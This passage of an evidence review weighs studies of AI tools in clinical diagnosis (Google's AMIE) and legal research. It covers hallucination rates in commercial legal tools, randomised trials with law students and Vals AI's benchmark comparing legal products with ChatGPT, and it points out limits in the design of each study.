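AMIE is an agentic workflow with a single agent, built on Gemini 2.5 with no medical fine-tuning. In five phases, each with its own prompts, it asks about the main complaint, takes a history, tests its leading hypotheses, presents possible diagnoses and answers questions. Throughout, it keeps a patient summary, a list of likely diagnoses, a note of missing information and a draft management plan. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays, so the results come from a mix of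 two base models.

Each patient was due to see a doctor or nurse practitioner within five days of the chat, and that clinician was sent the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks later, three internists worked out the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%.

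These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was often the clinician's own conclusion, and many clinicians had read AMIE's list beforehand. Accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

Internists also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The blinding was incomplete, since the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and about 70% of those guesses were right.

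In earlier studies with actors playing patients, AMIE had matched or beaten doctors, who had to work by text chat. That lead didn't reappear in the clinic, but there the clinicians could examine patients and read their records, which AMIE couldn't do, and could also use AMIE's own interview. Like the earlier AMIE studies, Microsoft's comparison of MAI-DxO with doctors put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they couldn't look anything up.

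A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This is limited reassurance, because a system that needed stopping 3% of the time would still get through 100 conversations without a stop about one time in 20. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care, so it couldn't test whether AMIE recognises an emergency. Two patients had to leave the study mid-conversation because the real reason for their visit was on the excluded list, though their charts gave a different one.

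AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on, but it did not predict whether the diagnosis was right. Workflows such as ConfAgents, which call in extra agents only when the model seems unsure, may therefore not work well in practice. The evidence is limited, because AMIE's list of possible diagnoses missed the correct one in only 10 cases, too few to reveal a weak link between confidence and accuracy.

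The study can't answer either of the two questions, because every patient talked to AMIE. There was no comparison group of ordinary visits, and no patient talked to Gemini with a simple prompt. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, 44 of them for visits where they had been able to read AMIE's material beforehand. In 75% of those 44, they called the material helpful for preparation, and in 57% they thought it had changed what they did. A plain model asked to take a history and write a summary might have earned similar ratings.

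### How often do legal research tools hallucinate?

Lawyers already pay for systems that combine a language model with a legal database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these systems on 202 questions between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, the parent company of Westlaw. All three use RAG, which the companies had advertised as avoiding or nearly eliminating hallucinations. LexisNexis also said that each prompt went through at least five checkpoints.

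Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support its claim, even if that claim was correct. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

This is stricter than checking whether the cited case exists. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case decided by another judge. The Westlaw tool produced an answer in which a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

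By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and the Westlaw tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly cited answers to 65% of the questions and the Westlaw tool to about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20%, mostly because 62% of its answers were incomplete.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions, such as those that divide federal appeals courts, so the rates don't estimate how often lawyers would encounter hallucinations in everyday use. They registered the questions before the test, so they couldn't pick ones the tools had already failed. The products have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

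All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but this was a poor test of whether a workflow beats a plain model. GPT-4 had no search, so access to legal sources could explain the whole difference. It was also instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess. Some of the tools' advantage came from declining to answer. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

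Better search would have prevented only some of the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of the Westlaw tool's. Reasoning errors were more common in the Westlaw tool and contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. It often found a relevant case but misread it, for example by treating one side's argument as the court's decision. An agent that checked each claim against its source might catch such mistakes, but the study didn't test one.

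Lawyers have to catch these errors themselves until something else can do so reliably. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and each extra claim takes time to verify. Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every claim and citation by hand reduces the time the tools are supposed to save.

### Law students with two kinds of AI

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a randomised trial that assessed the work people produce with such tools, rather than the tools' unedited answers. In late 2024, 127 law students completed six assignments, including analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

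Each student was assigned two tasks to do without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Vincent AI is a commercial tool that retrieves legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students reported how long each task took.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives the main results, with gains measured against no AI:

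| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| Retrieves legal sources | Yes | No |
| Quality gain on four of the six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all students' work | 3 | 11 |

Work done with either tool was therefore better on most tasks than work done without AI. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement.

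The 2025 version of the paper also reports that productivity, defined as quality divided by time, rose by up to 140%. This is more than the other figures would suggest, since a 28% gain in quality with a 28% saving in time would raise the ratio by only 78%. A few very fast students probably pulled up the average of the individual ratios, so the separate figures for quality and time are a better guide.

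The trial doesn't answer the workflow question, although the researchers set out to do so. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), describes the need to understand the marginal impact of "scaffolding", meaning the search, prompts and interface built around a model. But Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, and the students without scaffolding had o1-preview, a different base model. The trial would have needed a group using plain GPT-4o to separate the two effects. (The registration is also dated December 2024, after the trial had ended, so it gives less protection against selective reporting than one made in advance.)

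The result suggests that a better base model can improve the quality of legal work more than adding retrieval to a weaker one. Retrieval may have reduced hallucinations. According to the abstract of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. But the counts are small, and if both tools were equally prone to hallucinate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about one time in 17.

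Other trials address only the first question. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) compared GPT-4 with no AI and found large gains in speed but slight and uneven gains in quality. In a later trial with about 100 law students, newer AI tools improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Students who used AI early in that trial also did better after they lost access to it, as Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. These results are encouraging for AI help, but a plain chatbot could have produced them.

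### Legal tools against ChatGPT

*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, provides the fairest legal comparison because the general chatbot it tested, ChatGPT, could search the web. Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

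When the products gave an answer, ChatGPT was accurate 80% of the time and the legal products between 78% and 81%. With 199 questions, these differences are well within chance. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which Vals AI attributes to their legal databases. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed the most recent information, probably because the legal products often search only their own collections. L-MARS's main advantage over plain RAG was also its citations.

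For a lawyer, a 6-point lead on sources may be worth paying for, since a correct answer with a weak citation needs more work before it can go into a court filing. But the lead is not evidence for agents or multi-step workflows, because Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt and did not use the products' workflow features. Vals AI also specified which jurisdiction to search, which is part of the work a planning agent might do.

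A workflow might help with surveys of the law in all 50 states, which one question called for. On that question, Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave only an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT gave a correct and complete answer but didn't cite authoritative sources. Vals AI expects that a workflow designed to search each state's law would do much better. That is plausible because the work divides into 50 separate searches, but Vals AI didn't test such a workflow.

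The choice of products is another limitation. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025). Legal IT Insider notes that the market leaders are missing (*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Vincent AI and the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested are also missing. If vendors with poor results were more likely to withdraw, the published average is too favourable to legal products.

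Vals AI also had lawyers answer the same questions without generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products. The more detailed figures don't fit this result. Vals AI reports that the products won on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by 9 points where they did better. That would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, not the published 5 to 9. The study compared AI alone with lawyers alone, so it doesn't measure how well lawyers work with either kind of tool.

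Vals AI's more recent tests rank general models against one another. On *Immigration Bench* (2026), a set of 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law, Claude Fable 5.1 came first in October 2026 with 75.4%. A November test of 23 models measured how well they help people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes reports in *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A tenant facing eviction may need the address of a legal aid office more than an explanation of housing law, and multiple-choice bar questions don't test whether a model can provide that address.
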